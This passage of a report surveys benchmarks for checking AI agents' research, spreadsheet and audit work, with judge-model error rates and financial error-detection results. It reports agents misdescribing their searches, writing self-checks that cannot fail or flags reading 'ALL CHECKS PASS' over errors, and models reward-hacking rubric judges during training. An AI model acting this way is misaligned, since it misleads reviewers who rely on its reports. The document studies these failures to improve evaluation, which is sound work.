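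The estimate can also be too high. If the second searcher deliberately avoids folders the first has covered, the overlap shrinks, and with only 16 contracts in common the formula gives 90. It is better to use two methods that fail for different reasons, such as an AI search of the documents and a person working through the list of customers who have paid the company.

A simpler test is whether two lists agree. Jeong (2026) used this test in *Ko-WideSearch* to build a benchmark of 228 tables about Korean subjects. After one agent compiled a table, another listed its members from the question alone, and Jeong kept the table only if the lists matched closely enough. Jeong rightly calls this a proxy for completeness, since two agents can leave out the same item. A native speaker also audited a sample of the tables.

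### How often AI agents leave things out

Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WideSearch*, gave AI agents 200 questions that each required a full table of facts from the web, such as every concert on Taylor Swift's tours since 2010. They compared each entry with a reference table that several people had checked. These are the results for three models, each working as a single agent:

| Model | Share of its entries that were correct | Share of the required entries it got right |
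|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 48% |
| OpenAI o3 | 63% | 50% |

If the agents had filled in every required entry but got some wrong, the two percentages in each row would be equal. The percentages on the right are lower because the agents' tables were too short, as were those of every system tested. The best system completed 5.1% of the tables without any error, or 7% in the later conference version by Wong, Wang and colleagues (2026). People working alone completed 20%, so the standard was hard to meet.

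Agents often stopped too early. When the task was to list economic growth for every country in sub-Saharan Africa, Gemini 2.5 Pro found only regional figures and stopped searching. Its answer mentioned "several attempts", but the published record shows one search and one web page. A reviewer should therefore check the log of what an agent opened instead of relying on the agent's description of its search.

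Later models do much better. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led *WideSearch*, a rerun by OpenRouter, a company that provides access to many AI models. It scored 84.0% on a measure that combines the two columns above, although only 21 of its 100 tables were fully correct. The models could read only excerpts from search results, so agents that open whole pages should do better. OpenRouter also shows a run limited to one round of searching, in which the model was asked for all the clinics of a certain type near an address in Fresno, California. It returned a tidy table of three clinics, but there were six.

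Tracking what is missing seems to help. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes a system that monitors which cells of the required table are still empty and sends agents to fill them. On the original WideSearch questions, 83.9% of the entries it returned were correct, and it got 79.7% of the required entries right. Most of its gain over earlier systems came from finding more of the required entries.

But omission isn't always the main problem. In a subset of Jeong's Korean tables, GPT-5.5 found 86% of the items that belonged on the lists, and 85% of the items it listed were right, so it was about as likely to add an item wrongly as to miss one. It got only 19.3% of all the tables entirely right, mostly because it got details wrong about items it had found. Many of Jeong's longest lists cover sports seasons, which are easy to work through systematically, while a company's scattered records may be harder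 to work through.

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 900 questions, many of which have several correct answers. The best agent, Gemini Deep Research, gave exactly the right set of answers 66% of the time. In another 10% of cases it found all the correct answers but added wrong ones, and in 10% it found no correct answers. In the remaining 14% or so, it found some correct answers and missed others. Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent has to decide when to stop without any signal that the list is complete, and that failing to find something is different from establishing that it doesn't exist.

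Harder research tasks produce larger gaps. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tested whether seven recent models could reproduce the conclusions of 185 medical reviews. None recovered even half of the facts in those conclusions.

Agents that analyse data files make similar mistakes. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs in which an agent called DS-STAR scored zero, and in 405 of them the agent had produced a plausible but wrong result with no warning. The most common fault was using the wrong scope or selection of data. In one example, a program combined two tables by keeping only the rows that matched in both, which dropped a whole year of data.

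Yan and colleagues built a system that checks each step against the data it has already read. If an agent selects rows for "United States" when the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", the system blocks the step. It blocks a step like this only after reading every value in the column, because a value missing from a partial preview may appear further down. Errors in transforming the data fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%, but errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. The scope and selection category includes mistakes other than omissions, but the small improvement fits the idea that checks inside an analysis can do little about data that was never included.

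Sometimes the source itself is incomplete. In one task in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data agents on company-style work, agents had to count the location reports a courier app had sent in January. The app sent a report every half hour while a courier was waiting for a job, but the company's database had kept only the hourly ones. Of 47 completed runs, 29 gave the database's count of 13,575,751 instead of the correct 14,541,453. GPT-6 Astra identified the mismatch and wrote that its count didn't establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway. In the only run that passed, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used gaps in the reports' ID numbers to work out how many were missing, then checked the result against a second count of the hourly reports.

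## Can professional quality be written as yes-or-no criteria?

Suppose the agent now delivers its income statement as a spreadsheet, with all five ledgers loaded and every total correct. But the agent did the arithmetic elsewhere and typed in the results, so the cell for total revenue contains the number 12,900 instead of a formula. If someone corrects the North figure, the total won't change, and a reviewer who clicks on the total can't see which lines went into it. An experienced accountant would probably send the workbook back.

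The accountant complains that the workbook is hard to audit. "The workbook is auditable" is as vague as "the report is accurate", but a company can replace it with narrower criteria, such as "every total is a formula that refers to its line items". A rubric is a list of such criteria, each marked as met or not met. Rubrics for professional work often have more than a hundred criteria, so researchers usually have an AI model, called a judge model, do the marking.

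### From "auditable" to a list of criteria

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, present a benchmark called MBABench-2.0, whose rubric has 129 criteria. Here are five of them, with ways in which the invented company's workbook might fail:

| Criterion | What it requires | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
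| No hardcoded numbers in formulas | Formulas refer to the cells that hold the assumptions, except for constants such as 12 months | The tax formula contains "25%" instead of a reference to the tax rate |
| Simple, stepwise formulas | A formula with more than about three nested functions should become several steps | One cell removes refunds, converts currencies and sorts sales by date |
| Assumption sources | Each assumption has a source that a reviewer can find, or a label that marks it as a judgement, with an owner and a date | The growth rate has the note "per management" |
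| Cross-sheet value agreement | A figure is the same wherever it appears | Operating profit differs between the summary and the income statement |
| No errors under extreme-but-plausible inputs | The model still works after a large change, such as halving revenue | Halving revenue produces an error message in the margin row |

The fourth is an ordinary tie-out. The others are about how someone built the workbook, but they have the same parts as any checkable claim. For example, "about three nested functions" works as a tolerance.

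Other criteria need more judgement. One requires the workbook's structure to be the best fit for its purpose, and two experts could easily disagree about that. The rubric counts a violation only if a clearly better structure exists and the checker can describe it. The question is still subjective, but a checker who dislikes the layout has to propose another one, which others can assess.

Some questions have no right answer until a company chooses one. The agent's table shows cost of sales as 7,206, while many accountants would write (7,206), with parentheses to mark a negative number. Public codes for financial modelling leave such choices open, and firms settle them in internal guidelines. Poeltl and colleagues therefore gave every agent a short document of house standards, though not the rubric. The standards require costs to be negative everywhere, zeros to appear as dashes, and yellow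 to mean only "unfinished" or "review me". A positive cost of sales violates these standards, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether it would be acceptable elsewhere.

Conforming to a standard doesn't show that the standard is good. If a firm's convention is confusing, confusing workbooks will pass review until the firm changes the convention.

### How MBABench-2.0 works

Finance experts wrote all 101 tasks in the benchmark. In each, an agent receives a workbook of instructions, assumptions and questions, and must build a complete financial model. The experts estimate that a modeller with at least three years' experience would take 33 hours to complete the longest task. In another task, the agent must produce daily accounts for ten years, value the company and answer 130 questions.

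Of the 129 criteria, 93 apply to every task and 36 apply only where relevant, so each task has between 105 and 126. Fixed rules decide 20 of the 129, including whether all the answers are right and whether the file has hidden sheets. A judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol marks the other 109, which depend on context, such as whether the row labels are clear.

Because every task uses the same list of criteria, Poeltl and colleagues could test the judge on each one separately. For each criterion, they made one workbook that clearly met it and another with a planted violation, then ran the judge three times on each workbook. The judge raised a false alarm in 1 of 327 verdicts on the clean workbooks and missed the planted violation in 11 of 327 verdicts on the others.

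Real work was harder to judge. Experts marked 12 workbooks that agents had produced, giving 1,152 verdicts to compare with the judge's. The judge was 96.4% accurate. It wrongly flagged 1.82% of the criteria that the workbooks met and missed 11.1% of the violations. Those rates imply that it missed about 25 of roughly 220 violations. A judge that passed everything would have been right about 81% of the time, so accuracy makes any judge look better than it is when most criteria are met.

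The test covered more than 20 agents, each combining a model with a harness, the software that lets the model open files and use tools. The best, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. Wrong answers caused some of the failures. On tasks of medium difficulty or above, the most accurate agent answered every question correctly only 59% of the time. Of the attempts with wrong answers, 44% went wrong because the agent misread instructions, for example by paying a full monthly salary twice a month, and 28% because it used poor professional judgement.

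Correct answers weren't enough to pass, either. On the ten-year task, only Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork answered all 130 questions correctly. It still failed because it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon in its valuation model, and the model broke when important inputs changed substantially. A client who wanted one valuation might not mind, but one who planned to update it next year would have to rebuild much of the model.

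Nobody knows how many of these tasks a professional would pass. Poeltl and colleagues chose not to measure this because the result would depend on the professionals' experience, their deadline and whether anyone reviewed their work. Those are fair reasons, and the experts did show that the tasks have correct solutions. But without a human result, we can't tell from the 16% how far agents are behind professionals, only how often they meet a written standard.

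### Why a long rubric needs an allowance for violations

Suppose a workbook meets every criterion. The judge wrongly flags a criterion 1.82% of the time, so it passes each one with probability 0.9818. If all 109 judged criteria apply and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it passes them all is 0.9818¹⁰⁹, or about 13.5%. A rule that allowed no violations would therefore reject more than 86% of such workbooks. On average, the judge would raise about two false alarms per workbook.

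MBABench-2.0 avoids this by allowing a few violations at each of four levels of importance. The exception is that every answer must be right, which a fixed rule checks. For a perfect workbook, the binomial formula gives these chances:

| Importance | Criteria the judge marks | Violations allowed | Chance of no false alarms | Chance of staying within the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 11 | 1 | 81.7% | 98.4% |
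| Highly important | 35 | 2 | 52.6% | 97.4% |
| Important | 46 | 3 | 43.0% | 99.0% |
| Not absolutely crucial | 17 | 2 | 73.2% | 99.7% |
| All levels together | 109 | 8 | 13.5% | 94.6% |

Multiplying the four chances in each column gives the bottom row. This assumes the four are independent, which is doubtful, because a judge that misreads the layout of one sheet could wrongly flag several criteria at once. Still, some allowance is necessary.

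The drawback is that a workbook can pass with up to eight real violations, and it may have others that the judge missed. Poeltl and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate as an upper limit on the share of acceptable workbooks. The allowance also counts violations regardless of what they are. For example, an inconsistent sign convention could make a reader add a cost that should be subtracted, but it fits within the allowance because it counts as one ultra important violation.

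An allowance makes sense for a benchmark that has to grade about 2,000 workbooks automatically. A company with one quarterly report can do better by having a person check every criterion the judge flags. A perfect workbook would produce about two false alarms, which should take a few minutes to dismiss, and every real violation the judge finds would be corrected.

### What investment bankers would send to a client

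MBABench-2.0 uses one rubric for all its tasks, while *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) has a separate rubric, written by bankers, for each of its 100 tasks. The tasks are typical work for junior investment bankers, such as building a merger model or a client presentation, and took bankers five hours on average.

The rubrics average 150 criteria each. The bankers first graded work without a rubric, and each noticed different flaws in the same files. Committees then tried to write criteria from scratch, but they struggled to agree, and their rubrics were inconsistent across similar tasks. Lau and colleagues eventually gave them model-written drafts, templates for common tasks and target weights for each category. One category, transparency and auditability, covers whether the work discloses its assumptions and data sources.

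Many of the criteria are narrow. One requires the first year's cost savings from a merger to be 75% of $40 million. Another requires a company's revenue to match in two places in a presentation, and one agent failed it by giving $189.5 billion in one place and $201.0 billion in the other.

To test the judge, two bankers marked 1,356 criteria and a third settled their disagreements. The judge matched the settled verdicts 88.2% of the time, while the two bankers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time. Lau and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as reliable as a trained person, but these two percentages measure different things. When each banker is also compared with the settled verdicts, they score 90.9% and 85.8%, so the judge falls between them. This comparison favours the bankers, because their own marks helped decide the settled verdicts.

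The judge passed 18.6% of the criteria that the work had failed, and wrongly failed about 6.7% of those the work had met. It was more accurate on technical correctness (91.5%) than on transparency and auditability (84.4%), where it missed about a fifth of the failures. At the overall 6.7% rate, work that met all 150 of its criteria would be wrongly failed on about ten of them, and its chance of passing them all would be roughly 1 in 30,000.

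Lau and colleagues therefore based the pass mark on bankers' opinions. In 172 evaluations, bankers rated work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on a five-point scale and judged none of it "sendable as-is". The researchers counted the top two ratings as acceptable and found that a rubric score of 80% best predicted them. Work above that score was 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as work below it. One banker's approval predicted another's about equally well, with a ratio of 3.68. GPT-5.4 reached the pass mark on 16% of tasks. The best result on MBABench-2.0 is also 16%, but the tasks, models and pass rules are different.

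The rubrics also caught problems the bankers overlooked. Claude Opus 4.6 produced attractive spreadsheets in which most of the important values were typed in, like the 12,900 in the invented workbook. After comparing pairs of files without a rubric, many bankers admitted missing critical points such as this one. This is good evidence for writing criteria down, since these professionals knew the rule and still forgot to check it.

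### Deriving criteria from real documents

Professionals follow some standards that they rarely state. In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to recover these standards from finished work. They collected 1,723 public documents from 57 occupations in China's financial industry, with at least 20 for each. They only included documents written by people who do the job, so an academic paper about share prices wouldn't count as a share analyst's work.

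A language model reads each document and lists its structure, methods and conventions. The system keeps features that appear in at least 60% of an occupation's documents, which filters out individual authors' habits. Stock analysts' reports, for example, consistently include a risk section, even if nobody asks for one. The model then turns the features into criteria with definite scoring rules. A criterion can give one point for each of four named risk measures, but "The analysis is deep and thorough" is not allowed. Finally, automated checks look for overlapping criteria, unclear wording and disagreement between evaluators.

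Wang and colleagues compared these rubrics with ones that a model wrote from the task instructions alone. They measured how many of the professional standards in a separate set of documents each rubric covered. For 30 occupations whose documents are common online, coverage was nearly equal, at 90.7% and 89.2%. For 27 more specialised occupations, the rubrics based on real documents covered 99.1%, while those based on instructions alone covered 78.0%. A company can therefore probably have a model write a rubric for an ordinary market report from the instructions alone, but should supply past examples for something like a regulatory filing.

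This test favours the document-based method because it rewards a rubric for resembling other documents of the same kind, which isn't the same as quality. If 70% of analysts use a poor chart, the chart becomes a criterion, while a valuable check that only 40% perform gets left out. No independent practitioners reviewed the criteria. When a panel of judge models applied the general rubric for each occupation to 20 tasks, documents by practitioners averaged 73.7 out of 100 and the three AI agents averaged about 70. With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance. The practitioners also lost about a quarter of the points on criteria drawn from their own profession, so a missing feature doesn't always mean the work is bad.

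### Points for doing nothing

On MBABench-2.0, an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would generally score about 50%. Many criteria concern structure and format, such as having no hidden sheets, links to other files or macros. Good work must meet these conditions, but the unchanged workbook already does.

High scores can therefore mislead. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code averaged 90.1 points, yet no agent passed more than 16% of the tasks. If an untouched file earns 50, a score of 90.1 is about 80% of the way from there to a perfect score. Poeltl's team reduced the problem by giving less weight to nine criteria that the input workbook already largely meets. They also report the pass rate, since an untouched workbook can't pass with blank answers.

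Anyone who writes a rubric can first run it on a blank template. Criteria that the template meets may still be worth checking, since an agent could break them, but they shouldn't count as evidence of good work. The allocation of points matters too. MBABench-2.0 has 36 criteria for formatting and three for accuracy, but it fixes the weight of each category, so formatting carries 9.5% of the points and accuracy 19%. If every criterion had carried equal points, formatting would have counted twelve times as much as accuracy.

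### Checks that agents write for themselves

A good financial workbook has rows that test its contents, for example by confirming that the balance sheet balances, and a flag on the first page that turns red if any test fails. MBABench-2.0 requires both. Nearly every agent supplied a sheet of checks, but many of the checks were useless.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra forecast each figure as the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast was between the lowest and highest of those values. An average always falls in that range, so the check could never fail, even if a sensible forecast would have been twice as high. More often, agents compared their results with other figures in the same workbook, which can expose an arithmetic error but not an implausible assumption. In another task, an agent let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made its estimate of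 the market about 50 times too large.

The flags had a different fault in that they could show a pass when the workbook contained errors. Grok 4.6 wrote a formula that counted the cells containing "FAIL" in a column of checks and displayed "OK" if there were none. When a check broke, its cell contained an error value such as #VALUE!, which the formula didn't count, so the flag still showed "OK". Poeltl and colleagues found false flags like this in dozens of workbooks from several agents. Claude Opus 5 produced a summary that read "ALL CHECKS PASS" while the debt calculations contained errors.

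A broken check should return "cannot determine", and the flag should treat that as a problem. In Grok's workbook, the checks occupied rows 7 to 30. If every row holds a check, the flag should display "OK" only when all 24 cells contain "PASS", so that a missing or broken result turns it red.

The reviewer can also test a check by introducing an error it should catch. In a copy of the invented workbook, they could swap two digits in the correct operating profit and see whether the flag changes. If it doesn't, its earlier "OK" was no evidence that the figure was right. Astra's forecast check would fail this test too, because no change to the past figures could trigger it.

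Checking whether a workbook's figures are plausible requires a reference from outside the workbook. Fable 5.1 did this better than nearly every other model when it ran in Claude Code or Claude Cowork, often comparing margins or bond prices with stated outside ranges. But it sometimes derived those ranges from the workbook's own inputs, so the reviewer still has to check where they came from.

### Criteria that change once people see the work

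Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people struggle to finish a rubric before looking at any outputs. Their tool, EvalGen, uses a language model to suggest criteria and write several possible tests for each one. The user edits the criteria and marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the tests that agree best with those marks.

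Nine professionals who build products with language models tried to write yes-or-no criteria for the quality of outputs. They needed the criteria to grade outputs, but grading led them to revise the criteria. Some participants also went back and changed earlier grades. Those who started by grading still revised their criteria as they graded more. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before people have judged some outputs.

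A study of nine people can show that drift happens, but not how common it is. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that experts and ordinary users revised their criteria after seeing outputs. It notes that people may be discovering what they wanted all along, or they may be reacting to the peculiarities of the few outputs in front of them. Some themes appeared less often in the revised criteria, possibly because concrete examples narrowed people's attention.

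Before writing each rubric for BankerToolBench, bankers compared their own work with an AI agent's so they could include mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Their criteria may therefore fit that agent's mistakes better than those of later agents. FinProBench starts from human documents, which avoids this bias but doesn't reveal mistakes that only AI systems make.

A company can allow for drift and still follow the advice to set a tolerance before adding up the lines. It can try a draft rubric on several old reports, revise it, and then stop changing it before the next report arrives. If that report reveals a gap in the rubric, the reviewer should record the problem, add a criterion and apply the new version to every report they want to compare.

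### Training a model to satisfy a rubric

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. If a judge assigns the scores using a rubric, the model may learn to get higher scores without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions. One version learned from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models not used in training then marked the same answers against the same criteria. At each stage, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many all three outside models marked as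 unmet.

| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credits that the outside models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, most of the apparent improvement late in training was false. On a separate medical test, the model trained with that judge improved at first and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other model kept improving.

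The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The first kind of mistake is another reason to split criteria so that each contains only one requirement.

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Even with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that models grading with the rubric rated the trained model's answers above the untrained model's, while models judging overall quality without the rubric did the reverse. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Many criteria rewarded including a particular piece of content, so the model could satisfy more of them by adding content.

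*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for medical consultations. After training, the answers' coverage rose by five points, but their appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting level. The decline appeared only on criteria that the researchers had kept out of the training. Two judge models that were given no rubric also chose the untrained model over the trained one, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. Both studies use AI models to judge overall preference, so judgments from human experts would strengthen the evidence, but models from different developers gave the same overall result.

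Researchers have proposed several remedies. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality got worse as the total score rose, partly because training favoured the aspects with the most criteria. They compare answers on each aspect separately and use judgements of overall quality to find aspects that the rubric omits. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the problem by having a second, stronger judge regularly grade the model on unfamiliar questions. Its remedy, as *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises it, is to leave out randomly chosen criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

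Models may not always game the criteria. Lau and colleagues trained two small models on 80 of their banking tasks and tested them on the other 20. The smaller model's score rose from 1% to 13%, and the researchers saw no sign of gaming when they read its work. They don't rule it out, because the judge passes some criteria that the work hasn't met. The models were also so weak at first that they often produced no usable file, so they had many ways to improve without gaming.

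Most companies don't train models, but many let an agent revise its work until a judge passes it. The agent can then add whatever the rubric rewards, much as a model can during training, though these experiments tested only training. A company can guard against this by keeping some criteria out of the agent's instructions and feedback. It can also have an accountant compare the first and final drafts without the rubric. If the final draft scores higher but the accountant prefers the first, the rubric needs revising.

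## How many errors do such checks catch, and how many false alarms do they raise?

A checker's detection rate is the share of errors it finds, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct items it flags. A checker could detect every error by flagging every item, or avoid all false alarms by flagging none, so neither rate means much alone.

To measure detection and false-alarm rates, researchers need some reports they know are correct and others with known errors. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) provides both, using the annual filings of 43 large US companies. It contains one correct set of financial statements per company and 1,942 altered sets. In each altered set, Panda raised or lowered one figure by a chosen percentage, usually between 0.5% and 20%.

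Panda first tested a program with 15 fixed rules, such as the rule that assets equal liabilities plus equity.

| Kind of planted error | Example | Cases | Share the 15 rules caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Inventory changes, so current assets no longer sum to their total | 516 | 31% |
| Between statements | Net income differs between the income statement and the cash flow statement | 738 | 100% |
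| Between years | One of last year's balances changes | 516 | 14% |
| Chosen for size | Any one figure changes by anything from under 1% to over 20% | 172 | 32% |
| All | | 1,942 | 52.8% |

### Why thirty rules did worse than fifteen

The 15 rules raised no false alarms, but Panda had kept only rules that held exactly in the correct statements. Some held because of how Panda prepared the data. When a company didn't report total liabilities, for example, Panda calculated them by subtracting equity from assets, so the balance sheet had to balance.

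Whether the rules caught an error depended on which figure had changed and hardly at all on the size of the change. A rule with a tight tolerance catches almost any change, but only to the figures it covers. The detection rate fell from 52.8% with a tolerance of 0.01% to 38.6% with 1% and 21.5% with 5%. The wider tolerances had no benefit, since the 0.01% tolerance raised no false alarms.

Catching an error didn't always locate it, either. The program named the right figure for 62.6% of the errors it caught.

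Panda then extended the program to 30 rules. The new version flagged every error and every correct statement, so its flags were useless for telling them apart.

One rule Panda considered was that capital spending equals cash from investing. Capital spending is what a company pays for long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. Cash from investing also includes buying and selling other businesses and financial investments, which Panda's data didn't list. Suppose a company spends $480,000 on equipment and sells $440,000 of shares it held in other companies. Investing has used only $40,000 of its cash, so the gap is $440,000, or 1,100% of the correct figure. Panda found gaps of more than 1,000% in real, correct statements.

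No sensible tolerance could fix this rule, because the claim is false for most companies. Testing the rule on old audited reports, as one would test a draft rubric, would show this.

### Fourteen models with the same checklist

A person with accounting knowledge would know that a company can sell investments, and a language model might have learned it too. Panda therefore tested fourteen models on 105 cases, 43 correct and 62 with an error. It excluded a fifteenth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because too many of its requests failed. Each model received a checklist of calculations and an instruction to ignore small rounding differences.

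| Checker | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 rules | 51.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |

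Nine of the fourteen models flagged at least 95% of the correct statements. The seven in the last row flagged everything, so they were right only in the 59% of cases that had errors. Llama 4 Scout was right in 58.1% of cases, slightly less often than if it had flagged everything.

Claude Sonnet 4 classified every case correctly, while the later models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 raised a false alarm on every correct statement. A company that has tested one model for this work should therefore test its successor too.

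### Does the list include everything?

Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms. In 39, the model had found a real difference between the figures, but the difference wasn't an error. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, unpaid customer invoices and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an inconsistency because the statement listed total current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion consisted of items, such as prepaid expenses, that Panda's shortened statement left out. For Amazon, GPT-4.1 subtracted tax from pre-tax income and got $60.9 billion, while the reported net income was $77.7 billion. That shortened statement also left out the items that explain the gap, such as Amazon's share of profits from companies it partly owns.

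A calculator wouldn't have helped, because the sums were right. The checklist was partly to blame, since one of its questions was whether cash, unpaid invoices and inventory equal total current assets. For a company with any other current assets, the correct answer is no. The models also had to report either an error or no error, with no "cannot determine" option.

A footing claim therefore has to specify whether the list is exhaustive. Here are three ways to write the Cisco claim:

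| What the reviewer knows | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The list is complete | The listed current assets sum to the total | Would fail |
| The list is incomplete | The listed current assets come to no more than the total | Pass: 18.2 is less than 35.0 |
| Neither | The listed current assets sum to the total, if the list is complete | Cannot determine |

The second claim is weak because it would still pass if someone overstated Cisco's inventory by $16 billion. A better check would add the missing items from the full filing to the list and test for equality.

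Panda also published a revised checklist that tells models not to assume that the visible items make up the whole total. Panda didn't run it across the models, so it isn't clear how many of the false alarms came from the original wording. One model, MiniMax M2.5, flagged everything even without the checklist, which suggests that the wording isn't the only cause.

### The stray decimals

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect detection rate was partly due to a clue that real errors wouldn't provide. When Panda raised a figure of $532 million by 0.5%, it became $534.66 million, in a statement where every other figure was in whole millions. Some of the model's explanations mentioned the odd decimals.

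Panda then rounded the planted errors to match the surrounding figures and retested the model. Its detection rate fell from 100% to 79.0% (49 of the 62 errors), and it still raised no false alarms. Qwen 3 235B's detection rate fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1%. Panda didn't report rounded results for the other models, so some of their detection rates may also be too high.

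No checker could reliably find all the rounded errors. A 0.5% change to a figure of $100 million is $0.5 million, and rounding to whole millions can change a figure by that much.

The 79.0% detection rate is the most realistic in the study, but it comes from one prompt and 62 errors, and newer models have since replaced all fourteen models tested. The errors were also single, random changes, whereas someone committing fraud would probably change several figures to keep them consistent. The false alarm rate is uncertain too, because a checker that raises no false alarms on 43 correct statements could still have a true rate as high as 8.2%, the upper end of Panda's 95% confidence interval.

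### Errors that only the source documents reveal

Panda's models received only the finished statements. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also gave their models a list of transactions. To build their published benchmark, AuditBench, they took 371 statements from large companies, had GPT-4 invent transactions that would produce the figures, and then planted errors.

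In the example given to the models, $29.5 billion of unpaid customer invoices has been moved from Apple's current assets to its non-current assets. Both subtotals have been adjusted to match, so total assets are unchanged. Every footing claim, which checks only that the figures add up, would pass. To catch the error, a checker has to know where unpaid invoices belong.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both classified every financial statement containing an error as incorrect. This is weak evidence of detection, because according to the printed prompt, the input "will be an incorrect financial statement". The later steps are more informative. With one planted error, GPT-4 named the right kind of error 89.9% of the time and the right row 73.7% of the time. It completed the whole audit, including citing the right accounting standard and correcting the table, in only 4.1% of cases. Both models are now old,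 but newer ones may well still be better at noticing errors than at correcting them.

In *FinAuditing*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,102 cases from real filings in which the automated rules of the XBRL US Data Quality Committee had found an error. One task was to find a reported figure and calculate what it should have been. The best of 13 models, Fin-o1-14B, succeeded 13.86% of the time.

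That model's main problem was that 71% of its answers didn't follow the required format. The researchers limited every answer to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, which probably left too little room for a model that writes out its reasoning first. Every case contained an error, so the benchmark can't measure a false alarm rate. It also can't show that models find errors the rules would miss, because the rules had found every error in the benchmark. A company that wants to catch these particular errors can run the rules for free.

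*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts for invented businesses. The models had to record the transactions, draw up a balance sheet and report any contradiction between the documents. The models detected a planted contradiction in 1,110 of 1,380 attempts (80%) and identified its type in 994 (72%). These rates cover only bundles that contained a contradiction, so they don't show how often the models would raise false alarms on consistent bundles.

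Several models were much better at recording transactions than at adding them up. DeepSeek Chat produced a fully correct balance sheet for 6.7% of the bundles that contained no contradictions. When a program calculated the balance sheets from the model's own entries, 47.3% were correct.

The researchers also tried giving the program's results back to the models. If a model's balance sheet disagreed with its entries, it received a list of the differences and had one chance to revise. For three models, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but all three became worse at identifying contradictions in the documents:

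| Model | Change in contradictions correctly identified | Out of 23 bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −13 points | 3 fewer |
| Qwen 3 235B | −17 points | 4 fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −52 points | 12 fewer |

The first drop could be due to chance. Tumpati and colleagues think the list of differences led models to make the figures agree when they should have reported that the documents conflicted. A reviewer who sends a failed footing claim back to an agent should therefore ask for the cause of the gap, not just for figures that add up.

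### Matching figures that appear more than once

Long reports often repeat a figure in several tables. For instance, the mining company BHP's 2024 annual report gives its net assets of $49,120 million in three places. Comparing the copies is easy, but finding them is harder because a long report contains thousands of figures.

*Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (Pang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes CoFiTCheck, a system that finds figures in Chinese company reports that describe the same fact. The auditor's reports in the paper's collection have 8,825 figures on average, and about 73,000 unrelated pairs of figures for every pair that describes the same fact.

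CoFiTCheck works in two stages. First, a small language model converts each figure and its surrounding table into a list of numbers, so that figures with similar meanings get similar lists. The system discards pairs whose lists are too different. A larger model then reads the two tables for each remaining pair and decides whether the figures describe the same fact. The system hides the amounts from the larger model, which might otherwise match figures because they are equal and miss those that describe the same fact but disagree.

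The results use a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the reported pairs that are real, and recall is the share of the real pairs that the system reports:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

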